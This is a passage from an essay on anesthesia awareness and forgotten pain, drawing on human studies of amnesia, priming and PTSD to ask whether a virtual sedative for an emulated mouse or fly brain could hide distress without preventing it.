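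*Inverse p-zombies* calls such a patient an inverse zombie, meaning someone who appears unconscious but is conscious. The term reverses the idea of a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing.

An anesthesiologist told Dennett that when the team suspected a patient had been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine "to get us off the hook", with mixed success. That makes sense, because drugs of this kind mainly prevent new memories from forming, and the brain might already have stored the memory by the time the team became suspicious.

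Both halves of Dennett's drug exist, and rocuronium with enough midazolam would come close to the whole. But there is good reason to think that ordinary anesthetics do more than that. Patients whose drugs do little besides block memory don't lie still when something hurts them. The women in twilight sleep thrashed, and the colonoscopy patient screamed. Under ordinary anesthetics, Pandit's unparalyzed patients mostly lay still through surgery and never answered a command, which a drug that only blocked memory could not have achieved.

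This does not settle the matter for every patient, since anesthetics can suppress movement partly by acting on the spinal cord, which would keep patients still whatever they were feeling. The volunteer who followed instructions to imagine playing tennis under propofol shows that the ability to respond can also disappear before understanding does. Brain recordings help because they show that propofol at surgical doses changes how the whole cortex responds to stimulation, far more than blocking memory storage would require. Dennett's suggestion is almost certainly wrong as a general theory of anesthesia, but it may accurately describe a few minutes around intubation in a small share of paralyzed patients.

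Dennett also described a state between feeling pain and not feeling it. When people receive morphine after a pain has begun, many report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. If they receive the morphine first, they report no pain at all. Lobotomy patients also described intense pain that did not bother them. Aspirin instead makes the pain weaker.

This complicates all the evidence above. Vogt's volunteers rated their pain with a single number, which might not have changed much if a drug removed the distress but left the sensation alone. Midazolam reduces anxiety, so it could in principle have made the shocks easier to bear. A woman in twilight sleep might have felt her contractions but minded them less while the morphine lasted, though thrashing would be surprising in someone who did not mind.

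Dennett concluded that the everyday idea of pain is incoherent. It requires that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain and that pain is awful by nature, but some patients given morphine or a lobotomy say they are in pain and don't mind it. He held that no computer could have pain in this incoherent sense, but allowed that a robot might one day embody a good scientific theory of pain, and thought that considerate people would not kick such a robot.

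### Felt and forgotten, or never felt?

In 1992, Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that there is sometimes no fact about whether a person had an experience, such as pain, and then forgot it. They described two ways a brain could arrive at a false memory. An Orwellian brain has an experience and then replaces the memory of it, as the ministry in George Orwell's novel *1984* rewrites the records of real events. A Stalinesque brain edits the information first, and only the edited version becomes conscious. This name comes from Stalin's show trials, where the records were accurate but the events were staged.

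Their main example is an illusion. A red spot flashes on a screen, and about a fifth of a second later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves and turns green halfway. The brain cannot add the color change until the green spot has appeared, so either the viewer saw two separate flashes and the brain immediately altered the memory, or the brain delayed the experience until it had filled in the movement.

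Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that asking viewers to press a button as soon as they see red would not decide between the two accounts. They expect people to press it just as fast whether or not a green spot follows, which suggests that viewers are conscious of the red spot before the illusion begins. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the hand started moving before the viewer was conscious of anything. Because each account can explain every result, including what viewers say, Dennett and Kinsbourne call the choice "a difference that makes no difference". In their view, no point in the brain marks the start of consciousness, so an edit can't be placed clearly before or after the experience.

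Dennett and Kinsbourne write that the distinction between what someone experienced and what they remember becomes unclear only within a window of up to several hundred milliseconds, the time the brain takes to put an event together. Over everyday lengths of time, it works without trouble. If someone altered your memory on Monday so that you recalled a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you still would not have seen her on Sunday. Their argument therefore doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a patient felt an incision and forgot it, which could have been very reassuring because it would mean the patient had not lost a hidden half hour of agony. They also warn that if researchers wait too long to ask, "overnight, say", there may be no account left to collect, but losing the evidence for an answer is different from the question having no answer.

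The drug cases fall well outside the window. Vogt's volunteers rated their pain minutes after the shocks, many hours before the memory test. A patient who squeezes twice because something hurts has to keep the instruction in mind for at least a second or two. A woman in twilight sleep might cry out for hours. These people expressed the experience while it was going on, and amnesia kept them from reporting it later. To the extent that their signals indicated pain, the straightforward description is that they felt it and then forgot it.

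Very brief responses are harder to classify. A lightly anesthetized patient might have a burst of brain activity as the surgeon cuts, but it may not last long enough for the patient to respond by squeezing a hand. There may be no fact about whether the patient felt a flash of pain and immediately forgot it or never consciously felt it. Critics dispute this kind of indeterminacy even for visual illusions, and some argue that the evidence favors the Stalinesque account, in which the brain edits information before it becomes conscious. If they are right, there is a fact about the brief cases too, and pain that lasts for minutes is still real even if it is forgotten.

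With an emulation, the length of the window in laboratory time would depend on how fast the emulation ran. Dennett and Kinsbourne trace the window to the slow speed of signals between neurons, and a faithful emulation would copy those delays in simulated time. If the emulated brain ran a thousand times slower than a real one, a window of 300 milliseconds would last five minutes in the laboratory. A technician who saw signs of pain on the screen for two minutes would have watched about an eighth of a second of the emulated mouse's life, which is short enough for Dennett and Kinsbourne's doubt to apply. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster, two minutes in the laboratory would contain about 33 hours of the mouse's life, and their doubt would apply to almost none of it.

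## Can an experience that is not remembered do lasting harm?

Pain that someone forgets could still harm them later, for instance by making them anxious or more sensitive to pain. Nobody has shown that this happens to adults who wake during surgery and forget it, but hardly anyone has looked. Such harm is plausible because newborn babies and people with amnesia can keep some trace of an event they cannot consciously recall.

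### Patients who remember

The effects of awareness are much better known in patients who remember it. In NAP5, about three-quarters of the episodes lasted less than five minutes, but 51% of patients were distressed at the time and 41% had moderate or severe effects afterward, such as nightmares, flashbacks or fear of another operation.

In the NAP5 chapter on patients' experiences, Jaideep Pandit, Michael Wang and Jackie Andrade found that paralysis upset patients more than pain did. Paralysis was the main problem for two-thirds of the distressed patients, and only 11% named pain without mentioning paralysis. Two patients thought they had died. Another, who denied feeling either pain or paralysis, described "being alive only in the head" and later developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

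What patients thought was happening mattered more than how long the episode lasted. The typical distressing episode seemed to last three minutes and the typical neutral one a minute, but that difference could easily be due to chance. One patient was mistakenly given a paralyzing drug before the anesthetic and thought they were dying of a stroke. The anesthetist immediately explained that it was a mistake and could be fixed. The patient had flashbacks for two or three days and few problems after that. Another patient felt abdominal pain while paralyzed but knew that paralysis was a normal part of surgery, and was not worried about having another anesthetic.

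Of the 70 patients who were distressed during the episode, 55 had moderate or severe effects later, compared with 2 of the 68 who were not. The odds ratio is (55/15) ÷ (2/66), or 121. The true link is probably weaker, because the panel usually judged both the distress and the later harm from the same report. A patient who has had nightmares for years may also remember the original event as worse than it was. But some link almost certainly exists, and it would be worrying if it also held for patients who signal pain with a free hand and then forget.

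The lasting harm reported in NAP5 may not occur in patients who don't remember the event, because it seems to depend partly on the memory itself. Flashbacks and nightmares replay the event, and patients who believed they were dying did worse than those who understood what was happening. Someone who doesn't remember the event has no conscious memory to replay or misinterpret.

### Why estimates of post-traumatic stress differ

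People with PTSD relive an event through flashbacks or nightmares, stay on edge, and avoid reminders of it. Pandit and colleagues cite a review in which the proportion of aware patients who developed PTSD ranged from 0 to 70%. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers found the patients.

*Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Osterman, Hopper and colleagues, 2001) examined people who had reported an episode of awareness, on average about 18 years after their operations. Samuelsson and colleagues (2007) asked 2,681 consecutive surgical patients whether they had been aware during any earlier operation, and accepted 46 of the reported cases. *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial* (Leslie, Chan and colleagues, 2010) followed up confirmed cases from a trial of brain monitoring. *Psychological Sequelae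 of Surgery in a Prospective Cohort of Patients* (Whitlock and colleagues, 2015) did the same for three other trials.

| Researchers | Where the aware patients came from | PTSD in aware patients | PTSD in comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osterman and colleagues | Their own reports of past awareness | 9 of 16 (56%) | 0 of 10 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Questions to consecutive surgical patients | 1 of 46 (2%) | No comparison group |
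| Leslie and colleagues | Confirmed cases in one trial | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Whitlock and colleagues | Definite or possible cases in three trials | 5 of 35 (14%) | 14 of 184 (8%) |

People who are still troubled by an operation have more reason to take part in a study of it, which may partly explain Osterman's high rate. Samuelsson's method avoids this problem but may make the rate too low, because a patient whom awareness left terrified of hospitals might refuse a second operation and so never be asked. The table also leaves out milder trouble among Samuelsson's patients. Fifteen of the 46 had late psychological symptoms, which lasted more than two months in six of them.

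Leslie's 71% comes from only seven people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. Her patients were also already at high risk, and some had PTSD without having been aware. In Whitlock's study, 43% of aware patients scored above the cutoff on a screening questionnaire, but only 14% also had the range of symptoms that a diagnosis requires. Among patients who denied having been aware, the figures were 16% and 8%. A frightening illness, a long recovery or a bad hospital stay can all produce symptoms, so a study without a comparison group will overstate the harm from awareness.

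Whitlock's 14% is close to the 13% and 15% that earlier researchers got by pooling studies, and about one in seven is a reasonable estimate for patients who remember. However, in a careful study in Finland, Tanja Laukkala and colleagues interviewed nine patients about 17 years after documented awareness, along with nine similar patients, and found no difference in psychiatric illness or quality of life. Medical News Today quotes an accompanying editorial that expressed "cautious optimism" about the result. With nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference as large as Whitlock's.

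### Memories that come back late

A patient who remembers nothing on waking may remember later. In the Swedish study, Sandin and colleagues found six cases of awareness by interviewing patients in the recovery room, seven more one to three days after surgery, and another five one to two weeks after surgery. Pandit and colleagues describe a woman who pieced together her memory of a cesarean section over several months. While aware, she had forgotten that she was having surgery and thought someone was raping her.

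Researchers who study the effects of forgotten awareness therefore need to ask patients more than once what they remember. Otherwise they might attribute distress to unconscious memory when it came from a conscious memory that returned in the second week.

Giving a memory-blocking drug after a patient wakes does not erase a memory that has already formed. Thomas and Heinken (2025), in *„Auf einmal merke ich, dass ich wach werde …“* (roughly, "Suddenly I notice that I'm waking up"), describe a 36-year-old anesthesia trainee who woke about an hour into her own operation. She could not tell whether she was still paralyzed, so she tried to move, and heard the surgeon say that she was awake. Her anesthesiologist gave her midazolam and more anesthetic, but she still remembered the episode. Thomas and Heinken think it would have been better to deepen the anesthetic and speak to her reassuringly.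 She had felt no pain and did not find the experience traumatic.

### Testing for implicit memory

Researchers can test implicit memory without asking patients what they remember. In a word-stem completion test, patients under anesthesia hear a recording of words such as "tractor". After waking, they hear the beginning of a word, such as "tra-", and say the first word that comes to mind, which might be "train" or "travel". If patients who heard "tractor" say it more often than patients who did not, the recording has influenced them, even if none of them remembers it. Psychologists call this influence priming. Catherine Deeprose, Andrade and colleagues found it in surgical patients in 2004, and again in 2005 in patients whose brain-monitor readings had stayed below 60, the upper end of the range for surgery.

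Some patients might have a vague conscious memory of the word. Researchers can separate this from priming with the process dissociation procedure, in which patients complete word beginnings under two instructions. Under the first, they try to use a word from the recording. Under the second, they try to avoid any such word. Let *C* be the chance that a patient consciously remembers the word, and *A* the chance that it comes to mind automatically. If the two are independent, then:

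- a patient trying to use the word gives it with probability *C* + *A*(1 − *C*);
- a patient trying to avoid the word gives it with probability *A*(1 − *C*), because it slips out only when the patient does not recognize it.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *C*. If patients give the word 40% of the time when trying to use it and 30% when trying to avoid it, *C* is 10% and *A* is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33%. If their rate for similar words that were not played to them is 25%, the recording has raised the automatic rate by about 8 percentage points.

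*Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert et al., 2021) combined 61 studies that used tests of this kind, with 3,906 patients in 119 groups. The original researchers found implicit memory in 43 of the groups (36%). This does not mean that 36% of patients had implicit memories, because priming usually shows up only as a small difference in averages. If anesthesia always prevented implicit memory and each group had one test at the usual 5% threshold, only about six groups would show it by chance. Some researchers ran several tests on the same patients, and positive results are easier to publish, so the true share may be lower than 36%.

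Among patients who had general anesthesia, groups that received a benzodiazepine such as midazolam beforehand had about a third of the odds of showing implicit memory (odds ratio 0.35, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.93). This evidence is weak because the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis included patients under deep sedation. Linassi and colleagues also examined 20 factors, so about one would look statistically significant by chance. If the effect is real, a patient who has had midazolam is less likely to show any conscious or unconscious trace of an experience.

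Only 1 of 16 groups under deep sedation showed implicit memory, compared with 42 of 103 under general anesthesia. But most of the deeply sedated patients were not having surgery when they heard the words, which complicates the comparison. Linassi and colleagues suggest that surgery releases stress hormones that act on the amygdala, a structure near the hippocampus that helps attach emotion to events. Low doses of propofol block the hippocampus's response to emotional material but not the amygdala's. A painful event might therefore leave a stronger trace than a list of neutral words, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

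### What priming does not show

Priming is poor evidence that a patient was conscious. Awake people can be primed by a word that flashes on a screen too briefly for them to see, so a brain can process a word without the person experiencing it. Under anesthesia, the auditory cortex can still respond to music or speech while the rest of the cortex does little with the signal.

Some priming could nevertheless come from brief periods of awareness. Linassi and colleagues think that a painful moment in surgery may rouse a patient long enough to form an implicit memory but not an explicit one. A priming score cannot distinguish this from unconscious processing. Researchers would also have to test awareness while the words are played, for example by asking patients to move a hand left unparalyzed, and then compare priming for words heard when patients were responsive with priming for words heard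 when they were not.

Priming is also not a form of harm, since a patient loses nothing by being slightly more likely to say "tractor". Pandit and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether implicit memories from anesthesia have any bad effects. Odor is more definite, writing in a 2026 review that awareness without clear recall may show itself as changed behavior or depression, or not at all. Odor cites no study for this.

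### Levinson's staged emergency

In 1965, the South African psychiatrist Bernard Levinson published the best-known attempt to show that anesthetized patients can register a frightening event. Ten dental surgery patients were under deep anesthesia, confirmed by EEG, when the anesthetist interrupted each operation. Although nothing was wrong, the anesthetist read from a script that the patient's lips were too blue and more oxygen was needed, then said that the patient looked better and the surgeon could carry on.

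A month later, Levinson hypnotized the patients and asked them to relive the operation. Four repeated the anesthetist's words almost exactly. Four more became anxious or broke out of the hypnosis at that point, and two remembered nothing.

This result is hard to trust because the experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how many patients would have told a similar story after an uneventful operation. Levinson conducted the interviews himself and knew the script, so he could have given hints without meaning to. Hypnosis makes people more willing to supply details and more confident in them, whether or not they are true. Patients can also easily imagine a medical emergency during their own surgery. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the four who repeated the script nearly word for word, but their reports would be better evidence if the interviewer had not known the script.

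Later researchers mostly failed to find the same effect. In 1995, Ben Chortkoff and colleagues gave emotionally charged information to volunteers on low doses of propofol or desflurane, an inhaled anesthetic, and found that the drugs suppressed recall of it. Linassi and colleagues excluded studies that relied on hypnosis or had no control group, and both were true of Levinson's experiment. The experiment was also ethically dubious, because Levinson was trying to frighten people who could not respond.

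### Feelings that outlast the facts

Better evidence for emotional traces comes from people with amnesia who were awake throughout. In a 1911 demonstration, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient while shaking her hand. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the pinprick. However, Claparède's report covers only one patient and one pinprick, and she might have had some conscious memory that she could not put into words.

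In a 1995 study, Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed people colored slides and sounded a loud horn after one color. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides began to sweat at the sight of that color, as healthy people do, but could not say which color had come before the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could name the color but did not sweat. Brain damage can therefore impair learned fear without impairing factual memory, or the reverse. According to *Like a rolling stone*, people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of experiences and base decisions on it.

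A feeling can also outlast the memory of what caused it. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad film clips, and on another occasion happy ones, to five patients with severe damage to the hippocampus and five healthy people. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, the healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients five to ten minutes after the clips, and some patients remembered nothing. But the patients' moods lasted for at least half an hour. One woman cried for several minutes, could not recall a single detail afterward, and stayed sad for well over half an hour.

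The sadness seemed to last longer in the patients than in the healthy people. Feinstein suggests that people find sadness harder to cope with when they don't know its cause, though the researchers did not test this by telling patients the reason. The study had only five patients, but all five showed the effect. In a similar experiment, people with Alzheimer's disease also stayed sad for more than 30 minutes, even when they had no conscious memory of the films.

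These results apply only partly to anesthesia. Feinstein's patients were awake and had damage in one area of the brain, while an anesthetic affects the whole brain, probably including whatever sustains a mood. The experiment also followed people for only about half an hour. It suggests that a patient frightened near the end of an operation could plausibly wake up upset without knowing why, but it provides little support for the idea that a forgotten minute at the start of a three-hour operation causes depression months later.

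Whether researchers find such traces depends on the test they use. In rats, damage to the hippocampus removes the fear of a place where shocks happened but often spares the fear of a tone that came with them. A laboratory that checked only whether an emulated mouse avoided the place where a procedure happened could therefore miss a fear of sounds it heard there. Restoring the whole emulation from a copy saved before the procedure would leave neither kind of trace.

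### Newborn surgery without adequate anesthesia

Until the late 1980s, doctors often operated on newborn babies with little or no anesthetic. Many believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain as adults do, and that the baby would not remember it anyway. A better reason was that the anesthetics of the time could dangerously lower a sick premature baby's blood pressure. A common method was to give a neuromuscular blocker and nitrous oxide, which is too weak to produce full anesthesia by itself.

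In 1985, a premature baby named Jeffrey Lawson had heart surgery in Washington, D.C., after receiving a paralyzing drug but no anesthetic. He died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned that he had not been anesthetized and campaigned to change the practice. In 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that newborns should receive anesthesia for surgery.

The evidence also changed that year. Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues randomly assigned premature babies having heart surgery to receive the standard nitrous oxide and blocker, either alone or with the opioid fentanyl. Each group had only eight babies, but those without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications after the operation. The body's reaction to surgery can directly harm a fragile patient, whether or not the patient felt or remembers anything.

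In 1997, Anna Taddio and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects in 87 baby boys at their routine vaccinations four to six months after birth. Some were uncircumcised, and others had been randomly assigned as newborns to receive either a numbing cream or a placebo cream before circumcision. The boys circumcised with the placebo showed the strongest pain responses to the vaccination, followed by those who had received the numbing cream, and then the uncircumcised boys. The placebo group cried about twice as long as the uncircumcised boys.

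Parents decided whether to have their sons circumcised, so the uncircumcised boys may have differed in other ways. The comparison between the two creams is more reliable because the boys were randomly assigned to them, and it too suggests that less pain at circumcision led to a milder response months later. The circumcised boys could not have described the procedure and will never remember it.

The trace need not have been a memory of suffering, because injury early in life can make the nerves and spinal cord more sensitive, and that could happen in a baby who felt nothing. The babies in Taddio's study were awake and their nervous systems were still developing, so an adult under anesthesia may respond differently. The study shows that a painful event can change how someone responds to pain months later without conscious memory of it.

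### No evidence of harm

The most direct way to study the effects of forgotten awareness would be to follow up patients who squeezed a hand during surgery and remembered nothing. The 2018 review *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* found no evidence that responding without recall has any psychological consequences.

That statement offers little reassurance, because researchers have not looked hard enough to rule out harm. The two large forearm studies together found only 49 responders. Even if all of them had stayed psychologically well, the result would be compatible with harm in up to 6% of responders. The 6% comes from the same calculation as the limits on recall, with 49 patients in place of 12.

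A convincing study would have to be much larger, because ordinary surgery also leaves some patients with symptoms. If forgotten awareness raised the rate of PTSD from 7.6% to 14%, as remembered awareness did in Whitlock's study, researchers would need roughly 340 responders and as many non-responders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 11% response rate found in young adults, they would have to test about 3,100 patients to find 340 responders. If the harm were smaller, they would need more.

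Existing studies of remembered awareness cannot show whether forgotten awareness does lasting harm, because they put anyone who woke and forgot into the comparison group. If Whitlock's 184 comparison patients had responded at the 4.6% rate that Sanders and colleagues found, about eight of them would have been briefly awake. Nobody knows which patients those would be, or whether they did worse than the rest.

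The available evidence makes harm that is both severe and common unlikely. Millions of people have surgery every year. If one in twenty woke briefly during it and a large share of them later developed flashbacks or serious depression, doctors would probably have noticed more unexplained illness after routine operations. Mild harm, or serious harm in a few people, could easily go unnoticed. A patient who feels low for a week after surgery has many possible explanations and is unlikely to blame something they do not remember.

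Later harm is also a separate question from distress during the operation. Even if every responder were healthy a year later, that would not change what their hand squeezes indicated about their experience during surgery.

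## How could a virtual sedative hide distress instead of preventing it?

A programmer sedating an emulated mouse would have to decide which numbers in the model to change. Several obvious changes could make the mouse look well sedated without reducing any distress it felt. Nobody has an emulation detailed enough to test these changes, so the argument rests on evidence from humans and on how current models work.

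### Cutting the output

A programmer could easily write the equivalent of a neuromuscular blocker by setting to zero the output of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The virtual mouse would go limp, and an observer would see no reaction to a pinch of its tail. But the simulated brain would still receive the signal from the tail and process it as before, or more strongly if Pandit is right that paralysis arouses the cortex.

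A laboratory could hide distress by accident, because the link between brain and body is one of the crudest parts of current models. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon Systems reads only a few of them. If a sedative quieted the whole model just enough to bring those few neurons below the level at which the virtual body responds, the fly would stop moving, but the rest of its brain might still be active.

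*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique by Preserving Hope, points out that Eon's model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons in a living fly turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. The model relies instead on a virtual body that can already walk, groom and feed. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole connectome, and the video would look much the same. Preserving Hope uses this to argue that the fly is not an upload. It is also a reason not to treat a virtual animal's stillness as evidence that it isn't distressed, because the body's behavior reveals so little about the brain.

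### Switching off learning

A virtual counterpart to midazolam would alter synaptic learning. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, modelers represent synapses in ways ranging from fixed weights to rules that strengthen or weaken a connection based on its firing history. In a model with such a rule, a programmer could set the rate of change to zero during a procedure. The mouse might squeal and struggle throughout, but the next day it would show no fear of the place or the person's virtual hand.

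Holding every synapse in an emulation fixed would cause a more complete amnesia than any drug does. Bechara's amnesic patient still sweated at the color that had come before a loud horn, but the emulation could not form even that kind of trace. Some activity might continue for a while after the procedure in loops of neurons that excite each other, but once it died away, no trace of the procedure would remain.

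Laboratories have innocent reasons to keep synapses fixed. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that a brain model has so many synapses that small savings on each one greatly reduce the hardware and power needed. Researchers may also want an animal that behaves the same way in every experiment. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, associates fixed connections with the least realistic models and holds that a faithful emulation must include the full growth and pruning of connections. Many useful models will fall between the two.

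The 2026 fly models have fixed synapses. Eon's fly runs on the network described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). Asis (2026) writes in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* that whole-brain models built from the same connectome keep every synapse fixed and so cannot learn.

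These flies have built-in amnesia. If someone stimulated the neurons that respond to bitter tastes or looming shadows for an hour and then let the activity die down, the fly would walk to its food as usual, whether or not the hour had been unpleasant. There is no good reason to think a model this simple would find it unpleasant, but the fly's later calm isn't evidence either way.

Asis gave such a model a memory by letting one type of synapse change. These synapses are in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that learns about smells, and they connect cells that encode an odor to output neurons that carry the fly's response to it. When dopamine arrives, each synapse weakens in proportion to how strongly its odor cell fired, which matches measurements in living flies. Pairing an odor with a punishment signal then taught the model an aversion specific to that odor. Asis wrote the learning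 rule and injected the punishment signal, but could not test learning from rewards because sugar did not activate the model's reward neurons.

If the learning rule were switched off, the same odor and punishment signal would drive almost the same activity through the emulated fly's network, but the fly would not avoid the odor afterward. The rule is a small piece of code, of a kind modelers have known how to write for years. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes a model of part of a desert ant's brain that learned a route through a virtual landscape by weakening the synapses that were active along the way.

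### A dose that holds only at rest

A virtual sedative does not have to wear off the way propofol does, but it could still be too weak for a strong stimulus, as anesthetics sometimes are when a breathing tube is inserted. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and background activity supplies 11. A programmer raises the threshold to 15, and the neuron falls silent. A painful stimulus then adds 8 units, which brings the total to 19, and the neuron fires again.

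If the laboratory had chosen the dose by recording the brain at rest, it would have seen a quiet brain and noted that the mouse was sedated. Only a recording made during the procedure would show the burst of activity. Anesthesiologists know this problem well, and they measure the strength of inhaled vapors by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them. A much lower dose keeps an undisturbed patient asleep.

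The same change can also affect different cells differently. In Shiu's model every neuron has identical properties, so raising the threshold changes them all in the same way. A realistic mouse emulation would have many kinds of neuron, including some that inhibit others. A sedative that silenced the inhibitory neurons first could leave parts of the brain more active than before, and the average activity of the whole brain might not show it.

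### Cutting the input

A programmer could instead disconnect the senses. A pinch on the tail would not hurt because no signal from it would reach the brain. This would be an improvement over paralysis or amnesia. An observer would see no reaction, and a recording from the touch areas of the cortex would confirm that no signal had arrived.

The rest of the brain would still produce its own activity. If the mouse were awake, it would see and hear nothing and would not feel its body, which might frighten it. If it were asleep or partly sedated, it could have nightmares, and a monitor that detected only whether the mouse was connected to its surroundings would miss them.

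Surgical patients mostly report pleasant dreams, but they have ordinary brains that were recently awake. An emulation may not be in an ordinary state. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* tells the story of Emma, an emulation that starts as an average of many people's brains. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, its activity resembles dreaming or psychosis, probably with emotions and conscious thoughts in a disjointed stream. The paper argues that nobody could reliably tell whether an emulation was suffering in states so far outside the human range. A virtual sedative unlike any real drug could also put a normal emulation into such a state.

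The risk is smaller for models whose activity starts only with sensory input. Once the input stops, each neuron's accumulated signal decays, and a network without self-sustaining loops stops firing. But an accurate mouse emulation would have spontaneous activity, because real mouse brains do.

### Tuning until the mouse looks calm

A laboratory is unlikely to know in advance how much sedative an emulation needs. It will probably adjust the settings until the emulated animal lies still, a simulated brain-wave index drops, and the animal behaves normally the next day. Doctors who practiced twilight sleep worked in much the same way, adjusting the dose until tests showed that their patients were forgetting.

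A program can tune a virtual sedative by trying thousands of combinations of settings. Blocking motor output will satisfy a test for stillness, and freezing the synapses will satisfy a test of next-day behavior. A brain-wave index can also fall without sedation, as it did in Schuller's awake, paralyzed volunteers. A program that selects settings by these tests will not favor those that remove distress over those that only remove its signs, and it may find the second kind more easily if they require smaller changes.

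The company in Emma's story has set up a process like this, although not for sedation. When its staff flag a pattern of thought or behavior as a problem, software changes Emma's parameters until the pattern disappears. If staff flagged crying out, the software might relieve her distress, or it might only stop her from crying out.

Tuning a model for behavior can mislead, as a study of fly circuits shows. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested whether a model of the mushroom body did better with the real wiring than with a comparison version, under 200 combinations of the physiological values that a wiring map leaves out. On one measure, the real wiring did better in 51% of all the combinations, but in 88% of the 95 under which the model learned well. Modelers commonly tune a model until it works, and doing that first here would have given a much stronger result for the real wiring.

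The tuning also moved the model away from the recordings of real flies. The model learned best when one subtype of odor cell made up a small share of the activity. Among the 105 combinations in which that share was above 0.177, only 26 met the standard for learning. Recordings suggest that the share in real flies falls in this higher range. It is unclear from the study whether the model lacks something that lets real flies learn in that range or the recordings are a poor guide. A similar error in tuning a virtual sedative would be harder to catch, because there are no recordings of distress to check the tuned model against.

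Linssen and Koene propose judging emulations by tests of behavior and skill, then choosing the model that scores best for a given budget. They acknowledge that some biological processes have effects on behavior that are very hard to detect without specific testing. Their proposal makes sense for deciding whether an emulation can do a person's job or play the piano as the person did, but it is less suited to sedation, which is meant to change something that behavior may not reveal.

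### What counts as a report?

Sandberg suggested to Live Science that finding out whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation and asking it whether it feels conscious and is in pain. An emulated person could also describe an operation afterward, but an emulated mouse can only show that something was wrong, for instance by squealing at the time, or by freezing or avoiding a place later. A later sign can appear only if the model has a learning rule in the right circuit, the experimenter presents the right reminder, and the body can express the reaction.

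Eon's fly meets none of these conditions. It can turn, walk, groom and feed, none of which would count as a complaint. The aversion in Asis's model comes closer, because researchers treat avoiding a smell after a bad event as evidence of learning in living flies. But the aversion follows from a rule that weakens certain synapses when a punishment signal arrives. It would appear whether or not the model felt anything, so it is also weak evidence that a model has suffered.

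Whether a sedated fly shows an aversion would also depend on which learning rule the modeler had picked. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026) describes three competing accounts of what changes the synapses between odor cells and output neurons:

- The odor cell and the output neuron fire together.
- A dopamine neuron sends a teaching signal to the synapse.
- The odor cell fires and the dopamine signal arrives at the same time.

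A virtual sedative could silence a simulated fly's output neurons but leave its odor cells and dopamine neurons running. If learning requires the output neuron to fire, the fly would learn nothing and would seem untroubled the next day. Under either of the other two proposed rules, it would learn to avoid the smell. The punishment signal would be equally strong in all three cases. Until researchers agree on the rule, whether the fly later avoids the smell will reflect the modeler's assumptions as much as what happened to the fly.

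### How much a clean report tells us

A simple calculation shows why it is only slightly reassuring when an animal seems fine afterward. Suppose a sedated emulation has a 10% chance of being in distress during a procedure and, if it is, a 5% chance of remembering and showing it. Both numbers are invented, though 5% is in line with the evidence on surgical patients. Perhaps 3% of those who respond during anesthesia remember it, and the upper limits are higher.

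Suppose the emulation is in distress in 100 of 1,000 such procedures, and 5 of those lead to a later sign of it. The other 95 look just like the 900 without distress, so 95 of the 995 emulations that seem fine were in distress. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of distress only from 10% to about 9.5%.

Now suppose that the laboratory has a probe that looks for distress during the procedure and detects 60% of cases. It would flag 60 of the 100 and miss 40. Among the 940 emulations it passed, the share in distress would be 40 ÷ 940, or about 4.3%. In general, if *p* is the chance of distress beforehand and *d* is the chance that a check detects it, the chance that remains after a clean result is

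*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Check | Chance of detecting distress | Chance of distress after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| Later report, synapses fixed | 0% | 10% |
| Later report, weak memory | 5% | 9.5% |
| Probe during the procedure | 60% | 4.3% |
| Better probe during the procedure | 95% | 0.6% |

The formula holds only if the checks never raise a false alarm. If the 60% probe also flagged a tenth of the calm emulations, a clean result would leave a 4.7% chance of distress, slightly more than the 4.3% without false alarms. An alarm would be much less informative, though, because out of 1,000 emulations the probe would flag 60 distressed ones and 90 calm ones, so only 40% of its alarms would be real.

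The 60% is the most doubtful number, because nobody can measure how often a probe detects distress without an independent way to know when distress is present. The table's 10% starting probability is also a choice. Someone who thinks emulations almost certainly cannot suffer would start much lower, and a later report would still barely change their estimate.

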